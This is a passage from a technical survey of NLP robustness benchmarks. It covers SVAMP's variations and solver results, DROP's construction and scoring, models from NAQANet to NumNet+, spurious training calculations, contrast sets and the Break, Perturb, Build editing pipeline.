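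SVAMP began as 1,098 problems. Its writers discarded 98 that needed more than two operations, the maximum in ASDiv-A, to avoid testing solvers on longer equations. A volunteer from outside the project checked the remaining 1,000 for grammar and logic. Unlike the makers of some adversarial datasets, the writers did not select problems based on what a particular solver got wrong, so SVAMP is not biased against any one of the solvers they tested.

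### Results on SVAMP

For the main test, Patel and colleagues trained the three solvers on all of MAWPS and ASDiv-A and tested them on SVAMP. All the scores in the table are for solvers that used RoBERTa's word representations.

| Test | Seq2Seq | GTS | Graph2Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv-A, cross-validation | 76.9% | 81.2% | 82.2% |
| SVAMP | 40.3% | 41.0% | 43.8% |
| SVAMP, problems with one operation | 42.6% | 44.6% | 51.9% |
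| SVAMP, problems with two operations | 33.1% | 29.7% | 17.8% |
| SVAMP, question deleted | 29.2% | 28.6% | 30.8% |

Graph2Tree has the best overall score but does worst on problems with two operations, where the much simpler Seq2Seq is nearly twice as accurate. Overall SVAMP scores can therefore hide large differences between solvers. Without RoBERTa, Graph2Tree still scored 36.5%, while Seq2Seq fell to 24.2%.

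On SVAMP, the order-blind solver scored 18.3%, only 6.6 points above the 11.7% from always choosing the most common template. On ASDiv-A, it beat that baseline by 30 points. Using individual words without their order therefore works for about half of ASDiv-A but helps little on SVAMP.

Several of Graph2Tree's errors seem to come from such cues. David did 44 push-ups, 9 more than Zachary, and the solver added 9 to find Zachary's total. Kelly gave away 91 games and has 92 left, and the solver subtracted to find how many she had at first. For a school with 34 girls and 841 boys, it computed 34 − 841 to find how many more boys there are. Graph2Tree records which numbers are larger, which should have prevented this error. In another problem, a mother buys 57 packages of 53 T-shirts and also 34 trousers, and the solver added the trousers to the T-shirts.

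At least one of the listed errors comes from a flawed problem. A mailman delivers 5 pieces of junk mail to each block and 25 to each house in the block, and the solver must find the number of houses. This is impossible, because a house can't get more mail than its whole block. The solver wrote 5 ÷ 25, which follows from the story as written, but the answer key has 25 ÷ 5.

With the question deleted, Graph2Tree scored 30.8% on SVAMP, less than half its score on ASDiv-A under the same condition. Patel and colleagues take this as a sign that the question matters more in SVAMP. But the solver also did badly on SVAMP with the question included, which makes the comparison less clear. Deleting the question lowered its score by 13 points on SVAMP and 18 on ASDiv-A, or 30% and 22% of the original scores. These relative losses differ much less than the raw scores do.

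Low scores without the question are also partly a result of how such a collection is built. When several problems share a story but have different answers, a solver that sees only the story can get at most one of them right. UnbiasedMWP has about 3.5 questions for each story, so such a solver can solve at most about 28% of the collection. Yang and colleagues report that Bert2Tree scored 22.5% on it without questions, even after training on such problems. These figures show that the compilers made the questions hard to guess, but not how well a solver uses a question it is given.

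Accuracy depended most on how many numbers the text contained. Graph2Tree solved 78.3% of the SVAMP problems with two numbers, but only 25.4% of those with three and the same share of those with four. On ASDiv-A, the corresponding scores were 93.3%, 59.0% and 47.5%. Patel and colleagues conclude that current solvers cannot properly connect numbers to their context. A problem with two numbers only requires choosing an operation and an order, while one with three also requires deciding whether to use them all.

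### Which variations were hard

To find out which variations made SVAMP difficult, Patel and colleagues removed all problems with a given variation and calculated how much Graph2Tree's accuracy on the rest differed from 43.8%. A rise means the removed problems were harder than average. Accuracy rose by 13.7 points without the question-sensitivity group and by 4.5 without the structural-invariance group, but fell by 3.3 without the reasoning-ability group.

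These changes depend on how many problems were removed as well as on how hard they were. Taking out 69 very hard problems hardly moves an average over 1,000. The accuracy on the removed problems is more informative, and simple algebra recovers it. If N is the total number of problems, n the number removed, A the overall accuracy and Δ the change, then the accuracy on the removed problems is

A − Δ × (N − n) / n

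For "invert operation", which has 255 problems and a change of −10.2 points, the formula gives 43.8 + 10.2 × 745/255, or about 74%. The last column of the table shows the result for each of the nine variations.

| Variation | Problems | Change when removed | Accuracy on these problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same object, different structure | 325 | +7.3 | 29% |
| Different object, same structure | 69 | +1.5 | 24% |
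| Different object, different structure | 74 | +1.3 | 28% |
| Add relevant information | 264 | +5.5 | 28% |
| Change information | 149 | +3.2 | 26% |
| Invert operation | 255 | −10.2 | 74% |
| Change order of objects | 107 | +2.3 | 25% |
| Change order of phrases | 152 | −3.3 | 62% |
| Add irrelevant information | 281 | +6.9 | 26% |

Asking a different question about the same object seems about five times as harmful as asking the same kind of question about a different object, judging by the change in the average. But models are slightly less accurate when the object changes. Accuracy is between 24% and 29% on seven of the nine variations, and only the other two stand out as easy.

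Problems with an inverted operation were easy because inversion usually produces another ordinary school problem. Asking how many glasses of juice 12 oranges make, at 2 oranges a glass, is a standard division problem with two numbers and no irrelevant information. Patel and colleagues describe most of these problems as almost indistinguishable from those in ASDiv-A, on which the solver had trained. The inverted problems are also why removing the reasoning-ability group lowered the average. The other two variations in that group were as hard as the changes to the question.

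Problems with reordered phrases were also fairly easy, while those with reordered objects were hard, even though both changes can force the solver to take the numbers in reverse order. This may be because many problems carry more than one variation. For example, a problem with swapped objects may be hard because its question has changed too. The removal analysis can't separate these effects. That would require comparing only problems with a single variation.

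### Edited problems and unfamiliar problems

Graph2Tree scores 82.2% in cross-validation on ASDiv-A, where the training and test problems come from the same collection. Its drop to 43.8% on SVAMP combines the effects of editing the problems and of taking them from a different collection than the training problems. Liang and colleagues chose not to use the original test because its training data lack the variety of questions in SVAMP.

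Accuracy usually falls less than this when a model is tested on a new collection. When Graph2Tree was trained on either MAWPS or ASDiv-A and tested on the other, it lost only 7 to 9 points compared with cross-validation. SVAMP should be more familiar than that, since its seeds are in the training data and most of its topics and names come from them. The seeds themselves were not hard. They need only one operation, and Graph2Tree solved over 93% of the ASDiv-A problems with two numbers.

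A larger part of the 38-point gap comes from how many numbers the problems contain. Graph2Tree's overall scores and its scores by count of numbers imply that about 35% of SVAMP problems contain two numbers, compared with 68% to 76% in ASDiv-A. If ASDiv-A had SVAMP's mix of problems, the solver would score roughly 63% to 71% on it instead of 82.2%, which accounts for 11 to 19 points of the gap. The mix shifted because several of SVAMP's variations add a number to the text.

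The changes also made an extra number a less reliable sign of an extra operation. About three quarters of the problems in both ASDiv-A and SVAMP need just one operation, which uses two numbers. About 41% of all SVAMP problems need one operation but contain at least three numbers, compared with at most 9% in ASDiv-A. A solver trained on ASDiv-A can therefore do well there by using every number in the text, but this shortcut fails on a large part of SVAMP. The error about the T-shirts and trousers fits this explanation.

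Patel and colleagues also trained solvers on part of SVAMP. They divided the seeds into five sets and tested on the problems from one set at a time, after training on MAWPS, ASDiv-A and the SVAMP problems from the other four. The training data therefore contained no altered version of a test problem's seed. Adding about 800 SVAMP problems raised the best solver's accuracy by 21 points, to about 65%. Since this was only about a fifth more data, the gain must come mainly from the kind of problem added. Using the same training and testing procedure, Liang and colleagues later reached 72.6% with a solver that gives the question more influence.

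Patel and colleagues stress that 65% is still well below the scores on the older collections, but it is within the 63% to 71% that Graph2Tree's ASDiv-A results suggest for problems with as many numbers as SVAMP's. The comparison is rough, because a third number usually calls for a second operation in ASDiv-A but is usually a distraction in SVAMP. Still, it suggests that much of the remaining gap after the extra training was due to the ordinary difficulty of longer problems.

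UnbiasedMWP separates the two effects better because its original and new problems share the same stories. Unfamiliar topics or vocabulary therefore explain little of Bert2Tree's fall from 73.0% to 34.9%. When Yang and colleagues trained the same solver on the full collection, it scored 78.1% on the full test set and 75.5% on the original problems. The larger training set probably also helped, but the solver could clearly use the question. Its earlier training did little to teach this because each story came with only one question.

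The low scores on SVAMP are thus good evidence that solvers trained on MAWPS and ASDiv-A had learned shortcuts, and weaker evidence that their designs prevented them from learning anything better. Patel and colleagues wanted simple problems that any solver should handle, and they expected real progress to show on SVAMP even when a solver had trained only on other datasets. Training on SVAMP makes the test easier, but the scores are then harder to interpret because a solver may have picked up the habits of the people who wrote the variations, such as the way they phrase an irrelevant sentence.

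## DROP: questions that require counting, sorting and arithmetic over a paragraph

Each problem in ASDiv and SVAMP is a few sentences written to pose a calculation, whereas *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses passages from Wikipedia. The name stands for Discrete Reasoning Over the content of Paragraphs, where "discrete reasoning" means operations such as adding, counting and sorting. Dua and colleagues chose these operations mainly to test reading, since a system can't count the field goals in a game report without first finding each of them.

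A DROP passage has about 200 words, and most of its numbers are irrelevant to any given question. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2021), in *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks*, counted the numbers in the passage for each numerical question and found a median of about 18. In SVAMP, a single extra number often misled solvers.

### Collecting the questions

Dua and colleagues gathered about 7,000 passages that narrate a series of events and contain many numbers. History articles and summaries of American football games were especially suitable. They also took other Wikipedia passages with at least twenty numbers.

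Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then wrote the questions. A worker earned $5 for writing at least 12 questions, with answers, about a set of five passages. An answer could be a number, a date, or one or more spans of text copied from the passage or the question.

While the workers wrote, their questions were tested on BiDAF, a 2017 neural model that always answers by copying a span from the passage. Workers could submit only questions that BiDAF got wrong. They produced 96,567 questions, which Dua and colleagues split into 77,409 for training, 9,536 for development and 9,622 for a hidden test set. All questions about a passage went into the same set.

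Other workers then gave at least two more answers to every development and test question, and marked 0.7% of the questions as invalid. Dua and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.74 overall, 0.81 for numbers, 0.65 for dates and 0.62 for spans. The lower figure for spans may be partly due to different wordings of the same answer, such as "Kasay" and "John Kasay".

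### Types of question

Dua and colleagues labelled a sample of 350 questions by the operations they require. The percentages for each operation add up to 126% because some questions require more than one.

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 28.8% | How far above its estimate did a painting sell? |
| Selection | 19.4% | Which of two named men was the professor who helped produce a play? |
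| Comparison | 18.2% | Did Charles travel first to Castile or to Barcelona? |
| Counting | 16.5% | Which kicker kicked the most field goals? (also needs sorting) |
| Addition | 11.7% | An army captured a village on 2 March. What was the date of the next day's response? |
| Sorting | 11.7% | See counting |
| Set of spans | 6.0% | In which three villages did people die? |
| Coreference (working out whom a phrase refers to) | 3.7% | How many years after his marriage did James Douglas inherit his father-in-law's title? |
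| Other arithmetic | 3.2% | A church had 60,000 adherents and lost 75%. How many were left? |
| Other | 6.8% | What does AFR stand for? |

The painting sold for $16.3 million, and its high estimate was $12 million. A reader must find both figures, recognize that "how many more" means subtraction, and compute $16.3 million − $12 million = $4.3 million. BiDAF answered "$16.3 million", the sale price.

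The question about kickers doesn't mention a calculation. Matt Prater kicks a 43-yard field goal, and John Kasay kicks three, from 39, 44 and 42 yards. The reader has to find all four kicks, count them for each player, and choose the player with more. The lengths of the kicks are irrelevant, although they are the only numbers in the relevant sentences. BiDAF's answer, "Matt Prater", was wrong.

On average, a question in the sample depends on 2.18 separate spans of the passage, about 26 words apart. A fifth of the questions depend on at least three.

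### What the BiDAF filter left in place

Dua and colleagues used BiDAF, a fairly weak reading-comprehension model, to filter out questions it could answer. This is often called adversarial collection, and it differs from perturbation because they did not alter any questions. The filtering therefore doesn't test whether a better model's answer changes when the question does.

The filter also had no effect on the 45% of training questions whose answer is not a span in the passage, because BiDAF could not have produced those answers. A worker could therefore reuse one formula for such questions indefinitely without the filter rejecting them. In one common formula, the passage says that 22.5% of a population was German, and the question asks what percentage was not. *A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2019) introduced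 a reader, MTMSN, with an operation that subtracts a number from 100. MTMSN used it on 11.5% of the development questions and got 96.3% of those right.

In *NumNet*, Ran, Lin and colleagues (2019) also found that the right answer to a comparison question was often the option named first, because workers made new questions by replacing only the wrong option. "Germans or English?" became "Germans or Irish?", with "Germans" correct both times. Ran and colleagues had workers rewrite the comparison questions in the development set with the two options swapped. Adding questions with swapped options to a model's training raised its exact accuracy on the rewritten comparison questions from 65.3% to 69.1%, but its accuracy on the whole development set stayed at about 61%.

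DROP's questions were filtered so that one trained copy of BiDAF would answer almost none of them correctly. After retraining on DROP, BiDAF answered 24.8% of the test set exactly. Some of this improvement must be ordinary learning, since DROP's passages and questions differ from those BiDAF had trained on before. But the filter doesn't guarantee that other trained copies of BiDAF will fail on the same questions.

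### How DROP scores an answer

DROP has two scores. Exact match gives credit only if the answer is the same as the expected one after a program removes differences such as articles and punctuation. The F1 score also gives credit for partial overlap. If P is the share of words in the reader's answer that occur in the expected answer, and R is the share of words in the expected answer that the reader produced, then

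F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Dua and colleagues added the rule that an answer with the wrong number scores 0, even if other words match. For example, one question asks for the second longest field goal in a game, which was "47-yard", and a wrong answer might be "49-yard", the longest. The scoring program splits each answer at the hyphen, so one of the two words matches, and precision and recall are both 0.5. The ordinary F1 would also be 0.5, but DROP's rule makes it 0.

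For answers with several spans, the program pairs each expected span with the reader's best match and averages the F1 scores. Suppose a reader is asked for the villages where people died, which are Kavadarci, Negotino and Vatasha, and answers "Kavadarci" and "in Vatasha". The first span scores 1. The second has a precision of ½ and a recall of 1, so it scores ⅔. Negotino has no match and scores 0. The average is (1 + ⅔ + 0) / 3, or about 0.56, while exact match gives 0.

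When workers gave different answers to a question, the scoring program uses the one that gives the model the highest score. Hu and colleagues reported an F1 of 80.5 for MTMSN on the development set, but Al-Negheimish and colleagues got 75.0 when they counted only the main worker's answer. The scoring program was designed for short answers, and it later misjudged many answers from language models, as Hugging Face found on its *Open LLM Leaderboard*.

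### NAQANet

Readers of the time could only copy spans. Dua and colleagues therefore extended one of them, QANet, into a reader called NAQANet, for "numerically-aware QANet". It works in three steps:

1. A neural network turns the words of the question and the passage into lists of numbers that also reflect the surrounding text.
2. From these, it chooses one of four answer types: a span from the passage, a span from the question, a count, or an arithmetic expression.
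3. It produces an answer of the chosen type.

For a span, the network estimates how likely each word is to be the first or last word of the answer. For a count, it chooses a digit from 0 to 9 using a summary of the passage. It does not list the items it is counting, so the digit is more like an estimate.

For arithmetic, the network gives every number in the passage a plus, a minus or a zero, and a program adds up the signed numbers. *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering* (Min, Chen and colleagues, 2019) discusses a DROP question that asks how many yards longer Rob Bironas' longest field goal was than John Carney's only one. Bironas kicked from 37, 37, 40 and 25 yards, and Carney from 36. The correct signs are plus for 40, minus for 36 and zero for every other number, which gives 40 − 36 = 4.

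NAQANet chooses each number's sign separately, so it can give 36 a minus and every other number a zero, for an answer of −36 yards. Hu and colleagues addressed this with MTMSN, which generates several complete expressions and ranks them. NAQANet also can't multiply, count past 9 or return several spans. It has no operation for sorting, so to find the longest field goal it has to select the right number when it assigns the signs.

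### The first results

| Answer type | Share of development set | BERT, F1 | NAQANet, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 61.9% | 14.8 | 44.2 |
| Single span | 31.7% | 70.1 | 64.6 |
| Several spans | 4.8% | 25.0 | 17.1 |
| Date | 1.6% | 42.8 | 35.5 |

On the test set, NAQANet scored 47.0 F1. The best earlier reading-comprehension model, which was built on RoBERTa's predecessor BERT, scored 32.7. Dua and colleagues answered 560 test questions themselves and scored 96.4.

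BERT scored low mainly because it could only output copied spans of text. It scored 70.1 on single-span answers, so it could often find the right place in the passage. It did better than NAQANet on every type of answer except numbers, where NAQANet's advantage came mostly from arithmetic. Adding only the arithmetic output to QANet raised its test score from 28.4 to 43.0.

Dua and colleagues also looked for artifacts by training QANet with either the passage or the question blanked out. It scored 8.6 with only the question and 2.3 with only the passage. They hoped these low scores meant that DROP had few biases. But both models could only copy spans from the text they were given, so they could not produce most numerical answers. For example, if the wording of a "how many" question made 2 a likely answer, the question-only model could not have answered 2 unless the question contained a 2. The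 scores are therefore weak evidence about the numerical questions, which make up more than 60% of DROP. Al-Negheimish and colleagues later tested models that can produce numbers and found that they rely on such cues.

### Right answers from wrong calculations

Unlike ASDiv and SVAMP, which include an equation with every problem, DROP gives only the answer, so a program has to find calculations to train a model on. It tries every calculation that the model could output and keeps those that produce the right answer.

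The answer to the question about Bironas and Carney is 4, and the correct calculation is 40 − 36. But other subtractions also give 4, such as 41 − 37, where 41 is the length of a touchdown pass, and 10 − 6, where 10 is the length of another pass and 6 comes from the team's season record. NAQANet can also get the answer by predicting 4 as a count.

Such accidents are common. Min and colleagues found an average of 8.2 two-number calculations that give the right answer to each numerical question, with a median of 3. *A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem* (Shao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 5.1 and a median of 2, but it also covers questions with other types of answer and uses a different set of operations.

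NAQANet trains on all of these calculations at once. If Z is the set of calculations that give the right answer, and P(z) is the probability the reader assigns to calculation z, training tries to reduce

loss = −log Σ P(z), summed over all z in Z

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to 40 − 36, 0.6 to 41 − 37 and 0.1 to 10 − 6. These add up to 0.8, so the loss is the same as if the model had assigned 0.8 to the right calculation alone. Training also strengthens each calculation in proportion to its current probability, so it would strengthen 41 − 37 six times as much as 40 − 36. The model would learn to subtract the length of a field goal from the length of a touchdown pass, which would usually give a wrong answer on another game report.

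Min and colleagues replaced the sum with the largest single probability, so the reader trains only on the calculation it currently ranks highest. This raised the exact match of a BERT-based reader on numerical questions from 39.7% to 52.8%, but that of a QANet-based reader only from 43.8% to 45.0%. The method can still pick the wrong calculation, and would pick 41 − 37 in the example above. To reduce this risk, Min and colleagues mixed in the old method early in training. The new method probably works because the right calculations fit the wording of their questions in similar ways across thousands of examples, while the accidental ones do not.

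Shao and colleagues used the question's wording directly to choose a calculation. They trained a second network to reconstruct the question from a calculation, then trained the reader on the calculation that made the actual question most likely. The network should be able to reconstruct a question about Bironas' and Carney's field goals from 40 and 36, which the passage links to those kicks, but could hardly do so from numbers linked to a touchdown pass. This reader scored 70.3 F1 on numerical questions, compared with 55.6 when trained on all calculations and 68.7 with Min and colleagues' method. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing one calculation rather than training on all of them.

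Wrong calculations that happen to give the right answer can also inflate test scores, though by much less. Min and colleagues found that 92% of the correct answers in a sample of 50 development questions came from a correct calculation. Shao and colleagues found the same share in 50 correct answers from their own model. *Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Module Networks for Numerical Reasoning* (2021) describes a larger check of a different model. The model's first-choice calculation gave the right answer to 2,956 of 5,800 numerical questions, and in 620 of these cases another available calculation would also have given the right answer. In 28 of the 334 such cases inspected by hand, the model had used a wrong calculation.

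These figures suggest that at most about one correct answer in twelve was an accident, although the samples of 50 are small. The share also depends on the training method. Shao and colleagues examined another 50 questions that three versions of their reader had all answered correctly, but with different calculations. The calculation was right in 58% of cases for their own method and 10% for Min and colleagues' method. Because these questions were chosen for the disagreement, the percentages don't measure how often each version calculates correctly overall.

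### From NAQANet to NumNet+

Scores on DROP rose quickly after 2019. The table lists the main reading-comprehension models that Al-Negheimish and colleagues examined, and two that Ran and colleagues built.

| Reader | Main additions | Language model | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAQANet | Counts and arithmetic | None | 47.0 |
| NAQANet+ | Decimals, subtraction from 100, swapped comparison questions | None | 64.3 |
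| NumNet | A graph of which numbers are larger | None | 68.0 |
| GenBERT | Extra training on numerical data | BERT, small version | 72.4 |
| MTMSN | Subtraction from 100, several spans, ranking of expressions | BERT, large version | 79.9 |
| NeRd | Writes a short program that computes the answer | BERT, large version | 81.7 |
| TASE | Marks each word as part of the answer or not | RoBERTa, large version | 83.6 |
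| NumNet+ | Number graph and several spans | RoBERTa, large version | 84.8 |
| People | | | 96.4 |

The first big jump, from 47.0 to 64.3, came largely from two simple fixes. NAQANet recognized only whole numbers, so it could not use a figure such as 22.5%. It also could not subtract from 100 unless the passage contained that number. Ran and colleagues fixed both problems in NAQANet+. When they removed support for decimals, its F1 on the development set fell from 64.5 to 51.2. When they removed the added 100 instead, it fell to 55.3. The original NAQANet's low score was thus partly due to missing features, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that DROP's passages are difficult to read.

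Better language models were the other main reason scores rose. Hu and colleagues gave BERT the same kinds of output as NAQANet, and this model scored 67.4 on the development set, while NAQANet scored 49.2. Their additions in MTMSN raised the score to 80.5. Without the ability to subtract a number from 100, MTMSN scored 70.9.

NumNet's number graph addresses a different weakness in NAQANet, which has no direct information about which numbers are larger because it processes them much like other words until it assigns the signs. In one passage, 10.1% of a city's residents were under 18 and 56.2% were between 18 and 24. NAQANet+ answered that the under-18s were the larger group, and it gave the same answer when Ran and colleagues asked which group was smaller.

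In NumNet, a program first compares all the numbers in the question and passage, much as Graph2Tree does for word problems. It makes each number a point in a graph and connects the points with two kinds of arrow, one for "greater than" and one for "less than or equal to". The network then updates its representation of each number with information from the numbers connected to it, treating the two kinds of arrow differently. After the first update, the representation of 56.2 can reflect that 56.2 is larger than 10.1. NumNet repeats the update three times, which helps with questions that require ordering several numbers.

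To check whether the comparisons mattered, Ran and colleagues also tested a version that connected every number to every other without information about size. It scored 65.2 F1 on the development set, against 68.0 for NumNet, and 75.9 on comparison questions, against 80.4. So the graph's comparisons help, but less than the support for decimals did.

NumNet's graph also covers only numbers that appear in the text. One question asks whether more people were 40 and older or 19 and younger, and the passage gives percentages for narrower age groups. A model has to add these up and compare the totals, which are not in the graph. NumNet answered this question incorrectly.

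*NumNet+* combines NumNet's number graph with RoBERTa and can return several spans. It scored 84.8, which is 17 points higher than NumNet. Little of the gain can be due to the graph, because NumNet already had it. TASE uses the same version of RoBERTa without a number graph and scored only 1.2 points lower than NumNet+.

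## DROP questions rewritten by experts and by program

Two later projects edited DROP to test whether a model's answer changes when the question or passage does, which the BiDAF filter could not show. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, edited questions and passages by hand. Geva, Wolfson and Berant (2021), in *Break, Perturb, Build*, wrote a program that edits the questions and works out the new answers. Models that scored between 72 and 84 F1 on DROP typically lost about 20 points on the edited questions.

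### Contrast sets and consistency

A contrast set is a test item and a few close variants, most of which have a different correct answer. Because the edits are small, they usually leave any artifact in the original wording intact. A model that relies on the artifact therefore keeps giving the old answer, which is now wrong.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, covering tasks from reading comprehension to judging whether a film review is positive. They recommend that people who know a dataset well write the edits without looking at a model's answers. Otherwise the contrast set would mostly reflect that model's weaknesses, as DROP's original questions reflect BiDAF's.

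They score readers by consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a reader gets every item right, including the original. One passage in the DROP contrast set says that the Spanish regained Bahia from the Dutch in the spring of 1625 and repulsed the English at Cadiz that autumn. In the edited passage, the fighting at Cadiz took place in the winter of the year before. With some illustrative questions, this could give a set of three items:

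1. Original passage: which happened first, the recovery of Bahia or the defence of Cadiz? (Bahia)
2. Original passage: which of the two happened last? (Cadiz)
3. Edited passage: which happened first? (Cadiz)

A reader that always names the event the passage mentions first would answer "Bahia" three times and get one item right. A reader that understands "first" and "last" but assumes that passages tell events in order would get the first two right and the third wrong. Its accuracy on the set would be 67%, but the set would not raise its consistency score. For DROP, an item counts as right if its F1 score is above 0.8.

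Consistency is hard to interpret alone because it depends heavily on accuracy. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) calculates this relationship for pairs of items. Suppose a model answers 130 of 200 items correctly in 100 pairs. It can have at most 65 complete pairs, meaning pairs with both answers correct, and must have at least 30, since its 70 errors can affect at most 70 pairs. If the errors fell at random, it would have about 42. A model with 45 complete pairs is somewhat more consistent than its accuracy implies. A model with 150 correct answers and 55 complete pairs has higher consistency, but random errors would have given it about 56.

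Larger sets also lower consistency, because one mistake is enough to fail a set. Johnson and Marasović left DROP out of their reanalysis of the contrast sets because its sets vary in size.

### The DROP contrast set

Dua and several other creators of DROP also worked on the contrast sets. The team had noticed patterns in the workers' questions that made some of them easy. The most common answer to "How many" questions was 2, and questions about the order of events usually followed the order of the passage. Many questions, especially those about topics other than football, needed only one step. Three annotators spent about 16 hours making and checking edits of three kinds:

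- **Added reasoning step.** One question asks how much more a Basquiat painting sold for in 2007 than another did in 2008. The answer is $14,600,000 − $13,522,500 = $1,077,500. The edited question asks how much more a painting sold for in 2016 than those two combined, which is $57,300,000 − $28,122,500 = $29,177,500.
- **Inverted meaning.** "Shortest" becomes "longest", or "later" becomes "earlier". Some questions that asked for a count, such as "How many countries", now ask for a list, such as "Which countries".
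- **Reordered events.** The annotators swapped two events in the question, swapped them in the passage, or changed their dates so that the other event came first.

Some of these edits don't change the answer, such as naming the two events in the opposite order when a question asks which came first.

The collection has 947 edited examples in 623 sets. Gardner and colleagues tested MTMSN, the BERT-based model that ranks arithmetic expressions, and sorted 100 of the edited examples by type.

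| Questions | Number | MTMSN, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 9,622 | 79.9 |
| All edited examples | 947 | 54.2 |
| Sample: added reasoning step | 38 | 67.5 |
| Sample: inverted meaning | 37 | 53.2 |
| Sample: reordered events | 25 | 47.3 |

MTMSN's consistency was 39.0%, most of which follows from its two main F1 scores. If F1 is treated as the share of right answers and errors are random, a model with these scores would get both the original and the edited example right in 0.799 × 0.542, or 43%, of pairs. It would do worse on sets with more than one edited example, and sets have about 1.5 on average. The low consistency therefore mainly reflects the low score on edited examples, not a further weakness.

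The scores by type are more informative, although the samples are small. MTMSN did best on questions with an added step, even though they are longer and require more arithmetic, so extra difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The annotators modelled the added steps on common patterns in the training data, so MTMSN had probably seen similar questions. The same was true of SVAMP's inverted problems, the easiest variation for Graph2Tree.

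MTMSN did worst on reordered events. A model that guesses between two named events should be right about half the time, so the score of 47.3 suggests that MTMSN did about as well as guessing, as expected if it had learned to rely on the order of the passage. The score for inverted meaning is harder to interpret. Changing "How many countries" to "Which countries" changes the answer from a number to a list, and few DROP answers are lists. A model could understand the new question and still be bad at producing lists.

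The fall from 79.9 to 54.2 may also overstate the effect of editing, because it compares the whole test set with edited versions of a sample of it, and the sampled questions may have been harder to begin with. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025), GPT-4o scored 61.7 F1 on the original versions of a small sample of questions to which the annotators had added a step, compared with 83.1 on 1,000 examples from the test set. But another model, o3-mini, scored 84.3 on the originals for the whole contrast set, so the problem may be limited to certain questions. MTMSN's score on the originals would show how much it lost through the edits.

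People might also find the edited questions harder. Gardner and colleagues tested this on four of their ten datasets by having team members answer items that others had edited. Scores fell by 0.4 points on film reviews, 1.2 on arguments for and against a claim, 3.0 on applying a cause and effect to a new situation, and 6.8 on working out whom a phrase refers to. The team did not run this test on DROP. Given the small losses on the other datasets, the edits alone are unlikely to lower a careful person's score by 25 points, but adding a calculation is a different kind of edit from reversing the opinion in a film review.

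Like other perturbation tests, contrast sets can expose a failure but can't prove understanding, because annotators can write only a few of the many possible variants. Gardner and colleagues describe contrast sets as having only negative predictive power.

Better language models have improved scores on DROP more reliably than consistency. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) tested Flan-T5-11B, a language model whose training included DROP. They report that its consistency on DROP did not rise as much as its scores on the original questions, and that asking it to reason step by step did not help. Gill and colleagues later tested o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025, and measured an F1 score of 84.3 on the original questions and a consistency of 53.5%. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 70.9 and 35.5%.

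Part of this gap may come from the scoring. *Operadic consistency* (2026) found that differences between twelve language models under DROP's standard scoring program mostly reflected how closely they followed the expected answer format. When a right answer is marked wrong for its wording, the model loses one item in an average score but a whole set in a measure of consistency.

### Break, Perturb, Build

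Writing edits by hand is slow, and Geva and colleagues wanted many more of them, so they used a program. Rewording a question directly is difficult for a program because a small change in meaning can require a completely different sentence. Their program instead converts the question into a list of steps, edits the list, and writes a new question from it. One of their examples is "How many more native Hindi speakers are there compared to native Kannada speakers?"

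1. **Decompose the question.** A language model, BART, turns the question into five steps: find the native Hindi speakers, find the native Kannada speakers, take the number of the first group, take the number of the second, and take the difference. BART learned to do this from about 23,800 questions paired with decompositions.
2. **Edit a step.** A rule replaces "difference" with "sum".
3. **Write the new question.** Another copy of BART, trained in the opposite direction, turns the edited steps into a question about the total number of Hindi and Kannada speakers.
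4. **Compute the new answer.** The program searches the passage for two numbers whose difference is the original answer. If the passage gave 60,000 Hindi speakers and 25,000 Kannada speakers, the original answer would be 35,000, and the program would return 85,000.

The last step infers a calculation from the answer, so it can pick the wrong numbers, just as training on DROP can. The program therefore discards a question if more than one pair of numbers gives the answer, or if the original answer is below 10 and might be a count. The question about Bironas' and Carney's field goals fails both checks, because the answer is 4 and both 40 − 36 and 41 − 37 produce it.

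For other edits, the new answer is simpler to find. When an edit changes a question from which of two things is larger to which is smaller, the answer is the other option. When the program adds a yes/no comparison to a question with a numerical answer, it only has to compare two known numbers. If no such rule applies, a separate reading model answers the steps one at a time, and the program does any arithmetic.

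The table lists the six edit rules. Three crowd workers checked each question in a sample, and the last column gives the share that a majority approved.

| Rule | Example of the change | DROP examples | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a yes/no comparison | How many teams did a league start with? → Did it start with more than two? | 56,205 | 97.2% |
| Remove a step | How many adults live in Cunter, excluding seniors? → How many adults live in Cunter? | 3,425 | 82.4% |
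| Swap highest and lowest | Which group is smaller, people or households? → Which is larger? | 1,126 | 90.2% |
| Swap sum and difference | How many more Hindi than Kannada speakers? → How many in total? | 390 | 79.6% |
| Change the type of the last step | Which gallery opened first? → How many years later did the other open? | 85 | 55.1% |
| Replace "both" with "neither" | Do both plants include tree-like species? → Does neither? | 0 | No examples |

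This produced 61,231 examples from 63.5% of the questions in DROP's development set. Of these examples, 92% are yes/no questions. Workers checked 1,235 examples and judged 85% of them valid. Yes/no questions are nearly always valid but made up only a fifth of that sample, so the share of valid examples in the whole collection is closer to 96%. Among the 5,026 other examples, it is about 83%.

The collection also contains very few edits to arithmetic. Subtraction is the most common operation in DROP, but the program produced only 390 examples by swapping sums and differences. The program's checks remove uncertain answers but leave much of DROP's arithmetic untested.

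For some questions, the program can't compute the answer but can still limit what it could be. For example, the sum of two non-negative numbers can't be smaller than their difference. Geva and colleagues collected 3,323 such constraints for DROP and used them as an additional test of consistency.

### Invalid items and unfamiliar questions

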